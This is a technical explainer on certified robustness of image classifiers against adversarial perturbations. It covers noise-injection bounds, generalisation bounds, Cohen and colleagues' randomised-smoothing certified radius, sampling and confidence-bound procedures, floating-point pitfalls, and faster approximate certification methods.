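Here ε is a limit on the KL divergence or a higher-order Rényi divergence. H is zero when the classifier always gives the same label and reaches ln K when it chooses uniformly among K labels.

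The proof takes one label drawn from P and another drawn independently from Q. If the attack makes a right answer wrong, the two labels must differ, so the rise in error is at most the probability that they differ. The probability that they agree is Σ p_c q_c, and Jensen's inequality gives

$$\sum_c p_c q_c=\sum_c p_c e^{\ln q_c}\ \ge\ \exp\Big(\sum_c p_c\ln q_c\Big)=e^{-\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)-H(P)}$$

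Taking the worst δ and averaging over images completes the proof.

Without an attack (δ = 0), Q = P and ε = 0, but this bound is still 1 − E[e^(−H)], which is zero only if the output is deterministic. For the cat photograph with P = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the entropy is 0.80, so the bound is 0.55 even though the error probability has not risen. If an attack moves the output to (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), the bound is 0.59 and the error probability rises by 0.2.

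The excess comes mainly from drawing the two labels independently. Two independent draws from (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) differ 46% of the time, although neither is more likely to be wrong than the other. If the draws are coordinated instead, the probability that they differ can be as low as the total variation distance between the two distributions, and the same argument then gives R + ε.

Pinot and colleagues read their entropy bound as a trade-off in which noise must be large enough to reduce ε but small enough to keep the entropy low. The trade-off is real, but the bound is loose at high entropy. As the output approaches a uniform choice among ten labels, the bound approaches 0.9, while the damage an attack can do approaches zero. The entropy bound can still be smaller than the total variation bound when α is below σ and the outputs are nearly deterministic. At α = σ/2, for example, this requires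 an average e^(−H) above about 0.91.

### Noise in a hidden layer

If the developer adds the noise after a hidden layer, the formulas need the distance between the two images once they have passed through the earlier layers. Pinot and colleagues call the largest such distance the sensitivity. If ψ stands for the earlier layers, it is

$$\Delta_\alpha=\sup_{\|x-x'\|\le\alpha}\|\psi(x)-\psi(x')\|_2$$

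and Δ_α replaces ‖δ‖ in the formulas. The Rényi divergence is then at most βΔ_α²/(2σ²). If the noise is stronger in some directions than in others, σ² becomes the variance in the weakest direction.

If the earlier layers can stretch a change in the image by a factor of 3, an attack of length 0.5 can grow to 1.5, so the noise needs σ = 1.5 to give the guarantee that σ = 0.5 would give on the image. If the layers shrink every change by half, σ = 0.25 is enough. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also notes that training the earlier layers to be less sensitive lets the defender add less noise and so lose less accuracy. This doesn't always help, because layers that shrink the attacker's change may also shrink the differences between cats and dogs.

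When Pinot and colleagues added noise with σ = 1.55 after the first activation layer of a CIFAR-10 network, it still classified 90.0% of clean images correctly, whereas noise with σ = 0.5 on the image itself reduced accuracy to 82.4%. This does not show that hidden noise gives a better guarantee, because the noise levels are on different scales and a network can learn to enlarge its first-layer outputs until the noise hardly affects them. We cannot convert 1.55 into a certified ε without knowing the sensitivity of that first layer.

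The sensitivity formula also applies to attackers limited in a different norm. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031 allows an ℓ2 change of up to about 1.7. With noise of σ = 0.5 on the image, the total variation can reach 0.91 out of a maximum of 1, so the guarantee is almost useless.

More recent designs combine randomness with limits on how far each layer can stretch its input. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) describes a network that multiplies its features by a random mask after every normalised block and ensures that the output never moves more than twice as far as the input. The theorem above covers added noise, so it does not apply directly to such masks.

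### Other kinds of noise

The 2019 theorem covers more than Gaussian noise. It applies to the exponential family, a broad class of distributions with densities of the form

$$p(z)=\exp\{\langle t(z),\theta\rangle-u(\theta)+k(z)\}$$

where θ is a list of parameters, t and k are fixed functions, and u makes the total probability 1. If t and k cannot change by more than ω_t(s) and ω_k(s) over a distance s, then the Rényi divergence of every order is at most ‖θ‖ω_t(Δ_α) + ω_k(Δ_α).

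Laplace noise, for example, has a density proportional to e^(−|z|/b) for each number. Moving the centre by δ changes |z|/b by at most |δ|/b at every point z, so the log-ratio of the densities for the whole image is at most ‖δ‖₁/b, where ‖δ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute changes. This is a bound at order ∞, so the attack can multiply the probability of an error by at most e^(‖δ‖₁/b). Gaussian noise has no such bound, because its log-ratio grows without limit as z moves away from the centres. The Gaussian belongs to the exponential family, but its t does not meet the theorem's condition, so Pinot and colleagues had to prove that case separately.

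The order-∞ bound is poor against an attacker with an ℓ2 budget. Take Laplace noise with standard deviation 0.5, which means b = 0.354, and an attack of ℓ2 length 0.5 spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 picture. Then ‖δ‖₁ is about 28 and the bound is 78, which allows anything. KL divergence does much better here. For one number it is

$$\frac{|\delta|}{b}+e^{-|\delta|/b}-1\ \le\ \frac{\delta^2}{2b^2}$$

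so for the whole picture it is at most ‖δ‖₂²/(2b²) = 1. Pinsker's inequality then limits total variation to 0.71. That is a weak guarantee, but it is better than none.

### Does low training error carry over to new images?

The guarantee of 44% depends on the clean accuracy, which a developer can measure on test images that the network was not trained on. But can we know in advance that a robust randomised classifier which does well on its training images will do well on new ones? Pinot and colleagues answered with a bound on the generalisation gap, the difference between the error rates on new images and on training images. For n training images, K labels and a total variation limit of ε, the central quantity is

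$$\sqrt{\frac{N K}{n}}+\varepsilon$$

where N is the covering number, the smallest number of balls of radius α that together contain all the training images.

More exactly, this expression bounds the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the best classifier in a class can fit plus and minus signs randomly assigned to the training images. A class that can fit random signs can also fit chance patterns in the training set. The generalisation gap is at most twice the Rademacher complexity plus a term that allows for an unrepresentative sample, which is about 0.02 for 50,000 images at 95% confidence.

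The formula comes from grouping the training images by ball and by label, which makes at most NK groups. Within a group, a robust classifier's loss is within ε of its loss at the centre of the ball, so apart from ε the loss is the same for all these images. The random signs in a group of s images mostly cancel, leaving a sum of about √s. Adding these sums over all the groups gives at most √(NKn), and dividing by n gives √(NK/n).

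If the images lie close together, for example because they all lie near a low-dimensional surface, a few balls cover them and N stays small as n grows. Pinot and colleagues warn that otherwise N can become enormous. Covering a whole d-dimensional cube takes on the order of (1/α)^d balls, and for CIFAR-10 d is 3,072. The training images never need more than n balls, but they need all n if no two images are within 2α of each other. Then N = n and the first term is √K, or 3.2 for ten labels, which is too large to be a useful bound because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

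The bound is useful only if very few balls cover the training set. With 50,000 images and ten labels, the doubled first term falls to 0.1 only if 12 balls are enough. The doubled ε is also large, at 0.77 when α = σ. Smaller balls would reduce it, and the proof works for any radius, but each ball would cover fewer images. With σ = 0.5, reducing the doubled ε to 0.1 requires a radius of about 0.06.

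Newer results suggest that this dependence on dimension comes from the method of proof. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, proved that when there are two labels, robust learning needs at most a constant factor more training examples than ordinary learning, in the worst case over all data distributions. The bound on the number of examples depends on the VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that the class of classifiers can label in every possible way. It does not include the dimension of the images.

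Their method puts the randomness into the training set. It keeps each training example with probability ½, finds the classifier with the lowest worst-case error on the examples kept, and takes a vote among the classifiers from all possible subsets. When some classifier in the class makes no robust errors, the proof bounds how many examples the vote gets wrong when each is left out in turn. A classifier trained on an example gets it right, so any classifier that gets it wrong must have been trained without it. A class with VC dimension v cannot produce enough different patterns of mistakes for this to happen often, so the vote gets at most 60v examples wrong, however many there are. The theorem assumes that we can find the classifier with the lowest worst-case training error, which nobody can do exactly for a large neural network.

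*Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) splits the excess adversarial risk into the ordinary excess risk and a part due to the decision boundary's susceptibility to attack. In the worst case, some of the second part remains even if the learner knows the data distribution exactly, so more data cannot remove it. This is consistent with Hanneke and Shaeiri's result, because they compare the learner with the best robust classifier in a given class, and that classifier may itself have a high error rate.

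Another line of work avoids covering numbers by making the network's weights random. PAC-Bayes theory studies a classifier that draws its weights from a distribution W for each answer. Jin, Yi and Huang (2025), in *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier*, start from a standard bound of this kind for two labels. With probability at least 1 − η over the choice of n training examples,

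$$R\le R_{\mathrm{train}}+2\sqrt{\frac{2\big(\mathrm{KL}(W\|W_0)+\ln(2n/\eta)\big)}{n-1}}$$

where W₀ is a distribution over weights fixed before training. KL divergence has a different role here, as a measure of how much the weights have learned from the data. With 50,000 examples and 95% confidence, a divergence of 100 gives a gap of at most 0.14, while a divergence of 5,000 gives 0.90.

Jin and colleagues then add noise to the images as well, take the majority answer, and prove a bound on the error rate that still holds when an attacker changes each image within a certified radius. This bound depends partly on the spectral norms of the weight matrices (the largest factor by which each matrix can stretch its input) instead of the covering number. *Principal Eigenvalue Regularization for Improved Worst-Class Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2025) uses a similar argument to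 bound the error on the class the classifier handles worst, an error that an average over all images can hide.

*Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) studies strategic classification, where people change their own data to get a better decision. It shows that the best random mixture of classifiers can outperform the best single classifier in this setting. It also bounds the gap between a mixture learned from data and the best mixture, much as for ordinary classifiers, and the gap shrinks as the amount of data grows.

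### The experiments of 2019 and 2021

In 2019, Pinot and colleagues tested noise injection on a 28-layer Wide ResNet, a standard image-recognition network. They added noise to the images during both training and testing, because a network trained without noise loses most of its accuracy when noise is added at test time. They attacked the network with three methods, each of which keeps the change to the image small in a different norm. To account for the randomness, the attacks averaged over 80 noise draws at each step. The table shows the share of CIFAR-10 test images classified correctly.

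| Noise (standard deviation) | No attack | ElasticNet, ℓ1 (60 steps) | Carlini–Wagner, ℓ2 (60 steps) | Projected gradient descent, ℓ∞ (20 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.958 | 0.035 | 0.034 | 0.384 |
| Gaussian, 0.01 | 0.954 | 0.193 | 0.294 | 0.408 |
| Gaussian, 0.5 | 0.824 | 0.448 | 0.523 | 0.587 |
| Laplace, 0.5 | 0.846 | 0.464 | 0.494 | 0.589 |

Gaussian noise of 0.5 lowered clean accuracy by 13 percentage points and raised accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack from 3.4% to 52.3%. Pinot and colleagues also compared noise with the adversarial training method of Madry and colleagues. A network with Gaussian noise of 0.32 had almost the same clean accuracy as the adversarially trained one (87.6% against 87.3%), but was more accurate under projected gradient descent (56.6% against 45.6%) and under a 30-step Carlini–Wagner attack (51.2% against 46.8%).

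On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, Gaussian noise of 0.1 gave higher accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack than an adversarially trained network from Kurakin and colleagues (30.1% against 10.0%). It gave lower accuracy under projected gradient descent (6.1% against 23.9%) and on clean images (62.5% against 73.9%).

These figures show how well particular attacks worked in 2019, and those attacks seem to have been weak. With Laplace noise of 0.01, accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack rose from 18.4% after 20 steps to 31.3% after 60, although a longer attack should do at least as much damage. Pinot and colleagues warned that averaging over many more than 80 draws would weaken their results, but said that accuracy could never fall below the bound they had proved.

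That bound explains only part of the table. Gaussian noise of 0.01 guarantees almost nothing against an attack of length 0.05, yet it raised accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack by 26 points. This is probably because the attack searches for the smallest change that works, so its images end up just across the decision boundary, where a little noise can push them back. An attacker could respond by going further past the boundary. The projected gradient descent attack could change every number by 0.06, which allows an ℓ2 length of about 3.3. The guarantee at that distance is zero even with noise of 0.5, so the only evidence for the 58.7% figure is that the attack failed.

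We can calculate what the theory does guarantee by subtracting 2Φ(α/(2σ)) − 1 from the clean accuracies measured in 2019 with Gaussian noise:

| Noise level σ | Clean accuracy | Guaranteed, α = 0.1 | Guaranteed, α = 0.25 | Guaranteed, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.13 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.27 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| 0.32 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
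| 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.44 |

The best noise level depends on the budget. At α = 0.1, noise of 0.32 gives a slightly better guarantee than 0.50, because the extra noise lowers clean accuracy by more than it reduces the possible damage from an attack. At α = 0.5, the largest of the five noise levels is clearly the best.

In 2021 Pinot and colleagues reported a guaranteed accuracy of 0.45 at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, for networks with clean accuracy above 0.82. This is close to the 0.44 in the table. They used the better of the total variation and entropy bounds, but misprinted 2σ² as 2σ in the entropy bound. With 2σ², the entropy bound allows error to rise by at least 0.393 at α = σ = 0.5, so it cannot improve on the total variation bound's 0.383. The extra 0.01 may come from a slightly higher clean accuracy, but if they also used 2σ in the calculation, 0.45 is a little too high.

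Both papers scale pixel values from −1 to 1. On the more common scale from 0 to 1, a budget or noise level of 0.5 becomes 0.25. Even on their own scale, Pinot and colleagues judged the guarantees insufficient for budgets above 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and above 0.3 on CIFAR-100, a similar set of pictures with a hundred labels. Noise reduces accuracy more on CIFAR-100, where clean accuracy fell from 79.0% to 55.3% as σ rose from 0.01 to 0.5.

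## How does randomised smoothing certify a prediction?

A smoothed classifier labels many noisy copies of an image and returns the label with the most votes, so an attack on a correctly labelled image succeeds only if another label gets the most votes. A theorem gives a radius for each image within which no attack can succeed, and calculating it requires only the vote shares.

### From a sampled answer to a majority vote

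A limit of ε on total variation already protects the vote if p₁ − p₂ is more than 2ε, and the proof is short. After the attack, the leading label has a probability q₁ of at least p₁ − ε, and any other label c has a probability q_c of at most p₂ + ε. Subtracting gives

$$q_1-q_c\ \ge\ p_1-p_2-2\varepsilon\ >\ 0$$

so the leading label stays in front. The factor of 2 allows for an attack that takes probability from the leader and gives it to the runner-up. For the cat photograph with P = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the lead is 0.5, so the label is safe for any ε below 0.25. At 0.25 the attack could produce (0.45, 0.45, 0.1), which is a tie.

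With Gaussian noise, Pinot and colleagues have shown that ε = 2Φ(‖δ‖/(2σ)) − 1. Setting this equal to half the lead and solving for the length of the attack gives a certified radius:

$$2\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\!\Big(\tfrac12+\tfrac{p_1-p_2}{4}\Big)$$

This is 0.64σ for the cat photograph and 1.32σ for an image with p₁ = 0.99 and p₂ = 0.01. It can never exceed 1.35σ, even if every noisy copy gets the same label, because a bound based on total variation assumes that every event's probability can change by as much as the most affected event's. The probability of an event that starts at 0.99 changes much more slowly at first. A better certificate has to use the values of p₁ and p₂, not only their difference.

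### The certified radius

Cohen and colleagues proved such a result in 2019, with a larger radius than earlier certificates had given. Suppose that under Gaussian noise the base classifier f returns one label with probability at least p₁ and every other label with probability at most p₂. The smoothed classifier then returns that label at x + δ for every δ with ‖δ‖₂ < R, where

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_1)-\Phi^{-1}(p_2)\Big)$$

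Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.326, because 99% of Gaussian draws fall below the point 2.326 standard deviations above the mean. If there are only two labels, p₂ = 1 − p₁ and the formula becomes R = σΦ⁻¹(p₁). With p₁ = 0.99 and σ = 0.5, the radius is 0.5 × 2.326, or about 1.16. The total variation argument gives a radius of 0.66 for the same image.

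The theorem holds for any f, including a neural network of any size or even a random function. More noise increases R for a given p₁, but it also makes the images harder to classify, so p₁ falls. An image with p₁ = 0.99 at σ = 0.25 has a radius of 0.58. Doubling σ to 0.5 increases that radius only if p₁ stays above 0.88.

Like the total variation bound, the formula for the certified radius doesn't include the number of pixels. Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images can tolerate more noise before their content disappears, so a developer can use a larger σ and certify a larger radius. For example, averaging each 4 × 4 block of a 224 × 224 image gives a 56 × 56 image with a quarter of the noise. But the larger radius doesn't cover attacks that are more visible, because the same visible change spread over sixteen times as many pixels has four times the ℓ2 length.

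### Why the theorem is true

Suppose there are two labels, "cat" and "not cat". We know that f labels a share p₁ of the noisy copies of x "cat", but we don't know which copies. For a fixed attack δ, we therefore consider the worst case, in which the region f labels "cat" contains the smallest share of the noisy copies of x + δ that is possible given p₁.

We can build the worst-case "cat" region out of small patches. Each patch adds some probability under the original cloud and some under the attacked cloud. The total under the original cloud must reach p₁, and we want the total under the attacked cloud to be as small as possible. So we add patches in increasing order of the ratio of the attacked density to the original density, and stop when the total under the original cloud is p₁. Let S be the resulting region and t the ratio at which we stop.

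By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, any region A with probability at least p₁ under the original cloud has at least as much probability under the attacked cloud as S does. The part of A outside S has at least as much original probability as the part of S outside A. The ratio is above t everywhere outside S, so the attacked probability of the part of A outside S is at least t times its original probability. For the part of S outside A, the attacked probability is at most t times the original. The part of A outside S therefore has at least as much attacked probability as the part of S outside A. Since A and S share the rest, A has at least as much attacked probability as S.

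For Gaussian noise, summing the earlier log-ratio formula over the whole image shows that the ratio at a point z depends only on how far z lies from x in the direction of δ, and rises as z moves further in that direction. The set S of points with a low ratio is therefore everything on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to δ, so the worst base classifier is linear.

The noise along δ is a one-dimensional Gaussian with standard deviation σ. For S to have probability p₁, the boundary has to be at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p₁) from x. The attack moves the centre of the cloud towards the boundary by ‖δ‖, so the share of "cat" answers falls to

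$$\Phi\!\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_1)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\Big)$$

This exceeds ½ when ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p₁), which completes the proof. With p₁ = 0.99 and σ = 0.5, the share is at least 0.91 after an attack of length 0.5 and at least 0.63 after one of length 1. The guarantee holds for attacks shorter than 1.16, the length at which the centre of the cloud reaches the boundary.

With more than two labels, we apply the lemma twice. The leading label keeps at least the share above, and any other label rises to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₂) + ‖δ‖/σ). These bounds are equal when ‖δ‖ = R. For the cat photograph, R is 0.68σ. If we treated "dog" and "fox" as one label with a share of 0.3, we would get only 0.52σ.

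### In what sense is the radius tight?

Cohen and colleagues also proved that p₁ and p₂ alone cannot justify a larger radius. For any δ longer than R, there is a base classifier with exactly these probabilities whose smoothed label changes at x + δ. They construct this classifier using the flat boundaries above.

A smoothed neural network may be robust well beyond R, because the original network's decision boundary is usually not flat and at right angles to the attack. A two-class linear classifier, however, fails just beyond R, because smoothing leaves its answers unchanged and R equals the exact distance to its decision boundary.

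The theorem has an equivalent form, which Salman and colleagues and Levine and colleagues published later in 2019. Let h be any function with values between 0 and 1, and let ĥ(x) be its average over the noisy copies of x. Then

$$\big|\Phi^{-1}(\hat h(x))-\Phi^{-1}(\hat h(x'))\big|\ \le\ \frac{\|x-x'\|_2}{\sigma}$$

In other words, Φ⁻¹(ĥ) is Lipschitz with constant 1/σ, meaning that it changes by at most 1/σ times the distance the input moves. To recover the radius, let h be 1 when f returns a given label and 0 otherwise. Over a distance r, the top label's Φ⁻¹(p₁) falls by at most r/σ and the second label's Φ⁻¹(p₂) rises by at most r/σ, so they cannot meet before r = R. The Lipschitz bound also applies to a classifier that averages softmax scores instead of counting votes.

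The Lipschitz form also accounts for the starting probability, which total variation does not. A small attack can lower a probability near ½ by up to 0.40 per σ of distance, but a probability near 0.99 by at most 0.027 per σ, about fifteen times less.

Knowing more about the network can increase the certified radius. In *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025) considered a network whose score for a label changes by at most L times the distance the input moves. In the worst case, the score then falls from 1 to 0 over a distance of 1/L instead of all at once, so the averaged score falls more slowly. The gain is largest when the noise is small compared with 1/L and the network's confidence is low.

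L is hard to find. For a 110-layer network trained with noise of 0.5, multiplying the limits for the separate layers gave an L of about 10 billion, which is too large to be useful. A search near individual images gave 19, but a search can miss the steepest point, and too small an L makes the radius too large. Delattre and colleagues therefore present their larger radii as an explanation of why smoothed networks withstand attacks better than the theorem guarantees, not as certificates.

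### How a program computes the radius

Cohen and colleagues estimate p₁ by sampling, in three steps:

1. Run f on a small number of noisy copies, usually 100, and pick the most common label.
2. Run f on a large number of fresh noisy copies, usually 100,000, and count how often that label comes up. Use the count to calculate a lower confidence bound on p₁.
3. If the bound is above ½, return the label and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

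Step 2 needs fresh copies because a label chosen partly by luck in the first round would look more common than it is if the program counted the same copies again. If the first round picks the wrong label, that label's share in the second round will usually be below ½ and the program will abstain. The procedure uses one minus the lower bound on p₁ as the upper bound on p₂, which treats all the other labels as one.

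The lower bound on p₁ comes from a method that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. We choose an acceptable error rate η, usually 0.001. If the label came up k times in n draws, the bound is the value of p at which the probability of getting k or more is η. Smaller values of p would make k or more even less likely, so we rule them out. Whatever the true p₁ is, the bound exceeds it with probability at most η.

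Suppose the true p₁ is 0.99 and σ = 0.5, so the exact radius is 1.163. If 99,000 of 100,000 draws return the label, the lower bound on p₁ is 0.989 and the certified radius is 1.145. If 990 of 1,000 draws return it, the bound is 0.976 and the certified radius is 0.99.

The certified radius is limited even when all n draws return the same label. The lower bound p on that label's probability then satisfies pⁿ = η, so p = η^(1/n) and the radius is at most σΦ⁻¹(η^(1/n)). The table gives this maximum for η = 0.001.

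| Draws, all agreeing | Lower bound on p₁ | Largest radius | Largest radius at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.993 | 2.46σ | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.9993 | 3.20σ | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 3.81σ | 1.91 |

A radius of 4σ takes about 218,000 unanimous draws (Cohen and colleagues give the order of magnitude, 10⁵), and 5σ takes about 24 million. A fixed number of draws therefore limits the radius, which is why graphs of certified accuracy drop suddenly to zero at some point. Accepting a higher error rate of η = 0.01 raises the ceiling for 100,000 draws only from 3.81σ to 3.91σ. A developer who wants a much larger radius has to increase σ.

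All these draws make certification slow. On a 2018 graphics card, Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds to certify each CIFAR-10 picture and 110 seconds for each ImageNet photograph. They certified only 500 ImageNet photographs, which would take about 15 hours at that speed.

### Bounding the runner-up as well

Grouping all the other labels together is simple, but it makes certification impossible when p₁ is below ½. For example, if the labels' shares are 0.45, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.15, the full formula gives a radius of 0.36σ, but the simple version abstains. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) found that bounding the runner-up's share separately raised the average certified radius on CIFAR-10 from 0.50 to 0.61 at σ = 1.

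The program then needs a lower bound on p₁ and an upper bound on p₂ that hold simultaneously. Voráček splits the error rate η between the two bounds and computes the upper bound from the other label with the most votes. Delattre and colleagues argue that this is invalid and that η must be divided by the number of labels, which is 1,000 for ImageNet.

Voráček's argument is sound if the leading label has already been chosen using separate draws. The rival with the most votes has at least as many as the true runner-up, and more votes mean a higher upper bound. So the bound can be too low only if the true runner-up's own bound is too low, which happens with probability at most η/2. The objection applies if the same draws are also used to choose the leader, because the label with the most votes among many will tend to look more common than it is.

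Delattre and colleagues make their stricter rule less conservative by grouping labels. They use 100 initial draws to find the leading label and the runner-up, then put the other labels in one group, splitting it if it has more votes than the runner-up. This usually leaves three to five groups, so η is divided by three to five instead of 1,000, and the certificate remains valid. With 10,000 draws per image, the method did about as well as the better of the two standard ones at both low and high noise, with slightly larger gains on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10.

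### The ideal vote and the sampled vote

The certificate applies to the ideal smoothed classifier, but a deployed system has to predict from a limited number of draws. Cohen and colleagues use a separate prediction procedure, which compares the votes for the top two labels and abstains if a fair coin could plausibly have produced the split. At η = 0.001, it abstains on a 60–40 split among 100 draws but returns a label on a 70–30 split. With probability at least 99.9%, the procedure either returns the ideal classifier's label or abstains. It is also much faster than certification, taking 0.15 seconds per ImageNet photograph with 100 draws.

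On unaltered ImageNet photographs at σ = 0.25, the system abstained 12% of the time with 100 draws, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. Attackers can raise this rate while staying within the certified radius. In the example with p₁ = 0.99 and σ = 0.5, an attack of length 1.1 can lower the top class's probability to 55%. The ideal classifier still returns the right label, but a system with 100 draws will nearly always abstain.

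Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a smaller radius within which the leading class keeps a wider margin. In this example, its share stays above 80% for attacks shorter than about 0.74, and 100 draws are then almost always enough to decide the vote. An operator who cannot tolerate abstentions should therefore use a radius of 0.74 rather than 1.16.

The error rate η applies to each image separately. If a developer certifies all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images at η = 0.001, up to ten of the certificates may be false on average, and the developer can't tell which. This makes little difference to the reported accuracy, but it matters to someone who relies on the certificate for one particular image. The guarantee also assumes a single run with a number of draws fixed in advance. Repeating the procedure until it certifies an image raises the chance of a false certificate above η.

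### Floating-point arithmetic

The proof treats pixel values and noise as real numbers, but computers store a limited number of digits. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, showed that the resulting rounding errors can make certificates false. In their example, the standard procedure certifies a radius of 1.26 around a point that has an adversarial example at a distance of 0.8. They used the same weakness to produce false certificates for CIFAR-10.

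Rounding when noise is added can reveal the original pixel value. On a computer that keeps three significant digits, adding noise of 0.0123 to a pixel of 0 gives 0.0123. If the pixel is 1, reaching a similar value takes noise of about −0.988, and the result is 0.012, with no further digits. A base classifier that uses the last digits can therefore tell the two originals apart, even though the theorem assumes that the distributions of their noisy values overlap. Later rounding does not affect the guarantee, because the theorem allows f to be any function and that rounding is part of f.

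There is no obvious reason why ordinary training would teach a network such a trick, and the evidence so far suggests that the networks in use have not learned it. Voráček and Hein designed a sound version of the procedure that runs at nearly the same speed when pixel values come from a fixed grid, and needs only fair coin tosses as its source of randomness. For the image classifiers they tested, its certificates were very similar to the standard ones. The danger is greater when the network's supplier benefits from its passing certification.

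*Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) describes a search that uses rounding errors to find adversarial examples inside certified radii. It succeeded against exact certificates for linear models and against a widely used verifier for neural networks. Some attacks worked only because the software miscalculated the length of the change, but others were truly inside the radius. None of the targets were smoothed networks, though smoothing also ends by calculating a radius and comparing the length of a change with it. The proposed defence is interval arithmetic, which keeps a lower and an upper limit for every number and rounds them outwards, so that any rounding error makes the final radius too small rather than too large.

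### Fewer draws for the same guarantee

Voráček found two ways to use the draws more efficiently without weakening the guarantee. The first modifies the Clopper–Pearson bound, which is looser than necessary because n draws have only n + 1 possible outcomes. With 100 draws and η = 0.001, the bound never exceeds 0.933, so it is never wrong when p₁ is above that, even though an error rate of η is allowed. Voráček's version uses an extra random number between 0 and 1 to interpolate between neighbouring outcomes, which makes the error rate exactly η.

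He proved that no other valid bound is tighter, but the gain is modest. If 100,000 draws agree and the extra number is 0.5, the largest radius rises from 3.81σ to 3.84σ. The drawback is that two people with identical vote counts can report different radii.

Stopping early saves much more sampling. Often we only need to know whether an image is robust at a fixed radius r, which means deciding whether p₁ is above Φ(r/σ). For most images, far fewer than 100,000 draws are enough to decide this. Voráček calculates that if the true probability is 0.5 and the threshold is 0.4, 1,000 draws give the wrong answer about two times in a billion. But checking an ordinary confidence bound after every draw and stopping as soon as it crosses the threshold would raise the error rate above η.

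A confidence sequence avoids this, because its bounds hold simultaneously after every draw. Voráček builds one from a betting game. For each possible value of p₁, a hypothetical gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets on each draw at odds that would be fair if that value were correct. In a fair game, the chance of ever reaching 1,000 units is at most 1 in 1,000. So if the gambler reaches 1,000, we reject that value at η = 0.001, and the values that remain form the current interval. The program stops as soon as the whole interval lies on one side of the threshold.

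On CIFAR-10 with σ = 1, this method took an average of 531 draws to decide whether a picture was robust at radius 0.5. An earlier method by Horváth and colleagues, which tries 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 120,000 draws in turn, took an average of 1,976. At radius 2, the averages were 2,130 and 4,623 respectively. The saving varies between networks; after retraining, the averages at radius 0.5 were 2,206 and 4,150. The user has to choose the radius beforehand and gets only a yes or no, and a picture very close to the threshold can still take many draws.

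### Replacing the draws with an approximation

Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, run the network once on the clean image instead of running it on noisy copies. They calculate how its inner features respond to very small changes and, assuming the features respond to the noise in the same proportion, estimate a Gaussian distribution for the network's raw outputs. They then convert this into a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over lists of probabilities that add up to one. Sampling from it takes little compute, so they draw 100,000 lists, count how often the chosen label has the highest probability and apply the Clopper–Pearson bound.

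This reduced the time per image from 9.8 to 0.7 seconds on CIFAR-10 and from 123.5 to 10.8 seconds on ImageNet. On a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, a compact network took 1.4 seconds instead of 691.

But the confidence bound now applies to the Dirichlet distribution, while the theorem requires a bound on the network's answers under noise. Lin and colleagues prove that the conversion to a Dirichlet distribution is accurate when the outputs vary little, but their proof doesn't cover the assumption of proportional response. That assumption is reasonable only for small noise, whereas noise with σ = 0.5 on a CIFAR-10 picture has a typical length of about 28. The certified radius isn't adjusted for errors from either the conversion or the assumption.

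Their own results suggest that the error is large. For CIFAR-10 networks trained without noise, at σ = 0.5, they report that real sampling certified 8.4% of pictures with the correct label at radius zero, while the approximation certified 85.4%. Certification at radius zero only requires the correct label to win more than half of the noisy votes. Sampling measures that vote directly, so most of the approximate certificates appear to be false. The approximation may be useful as a quick estimate, but its radii are not certificates in the sense of the theorem.

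### Guarantees that hold on average

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* proposes a test that needs little computation and is allowed to be wrong for a small share of images. It adds noise to the image once, runs the network, and approves the image if the score for its label is above a threshold. To set the threshold, the developer runs the full certificate on 200 to 500 unlabelled images and checks how often the test approves an image that the full certificate rejects. The guarantee is that, on average over future images, the chance that the test approves an image whose label an attack has changed is at most 5%.

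The threshold must allow for attacks on the quick test itself. The test's chance of approving an image is an average under Gaussian noise, so the worst-case formula from the proof above applies. For the rate to stay below 5% after an attack of length r, the rate on clean images must be below Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − r/σ). With σ = 0.5, this is 2.7% for r = 0.14 and 0.4% for r = 0.5. For r = 0.75 it is 0.08%, which is too low to verify with 500 images, so the basic method certifies nothing at that radius.

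On ImageNet at radius 0.14, the quick test accepted 56% of the photographs using 51 runs of the network for each, 50 of them to choose the label. The full certificate used 2,000 runs and accepted 70%. At radius 0.5, the shares were 29% and 55%. The full certificate can also be used only on photographs that the quick test rejects. At radius 0.14, this accepted 72%, including some that the full certificate would have rejected, and took an average of 829 runs per photograph.

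Using more draws to set the threshold in advance extends the method to larger radii. With up to 20,000 draws per image, the method approved 39% of photographs at radius 0.75 for a vision transformer, a newer type of image network, compared with 60% for the full certificate.

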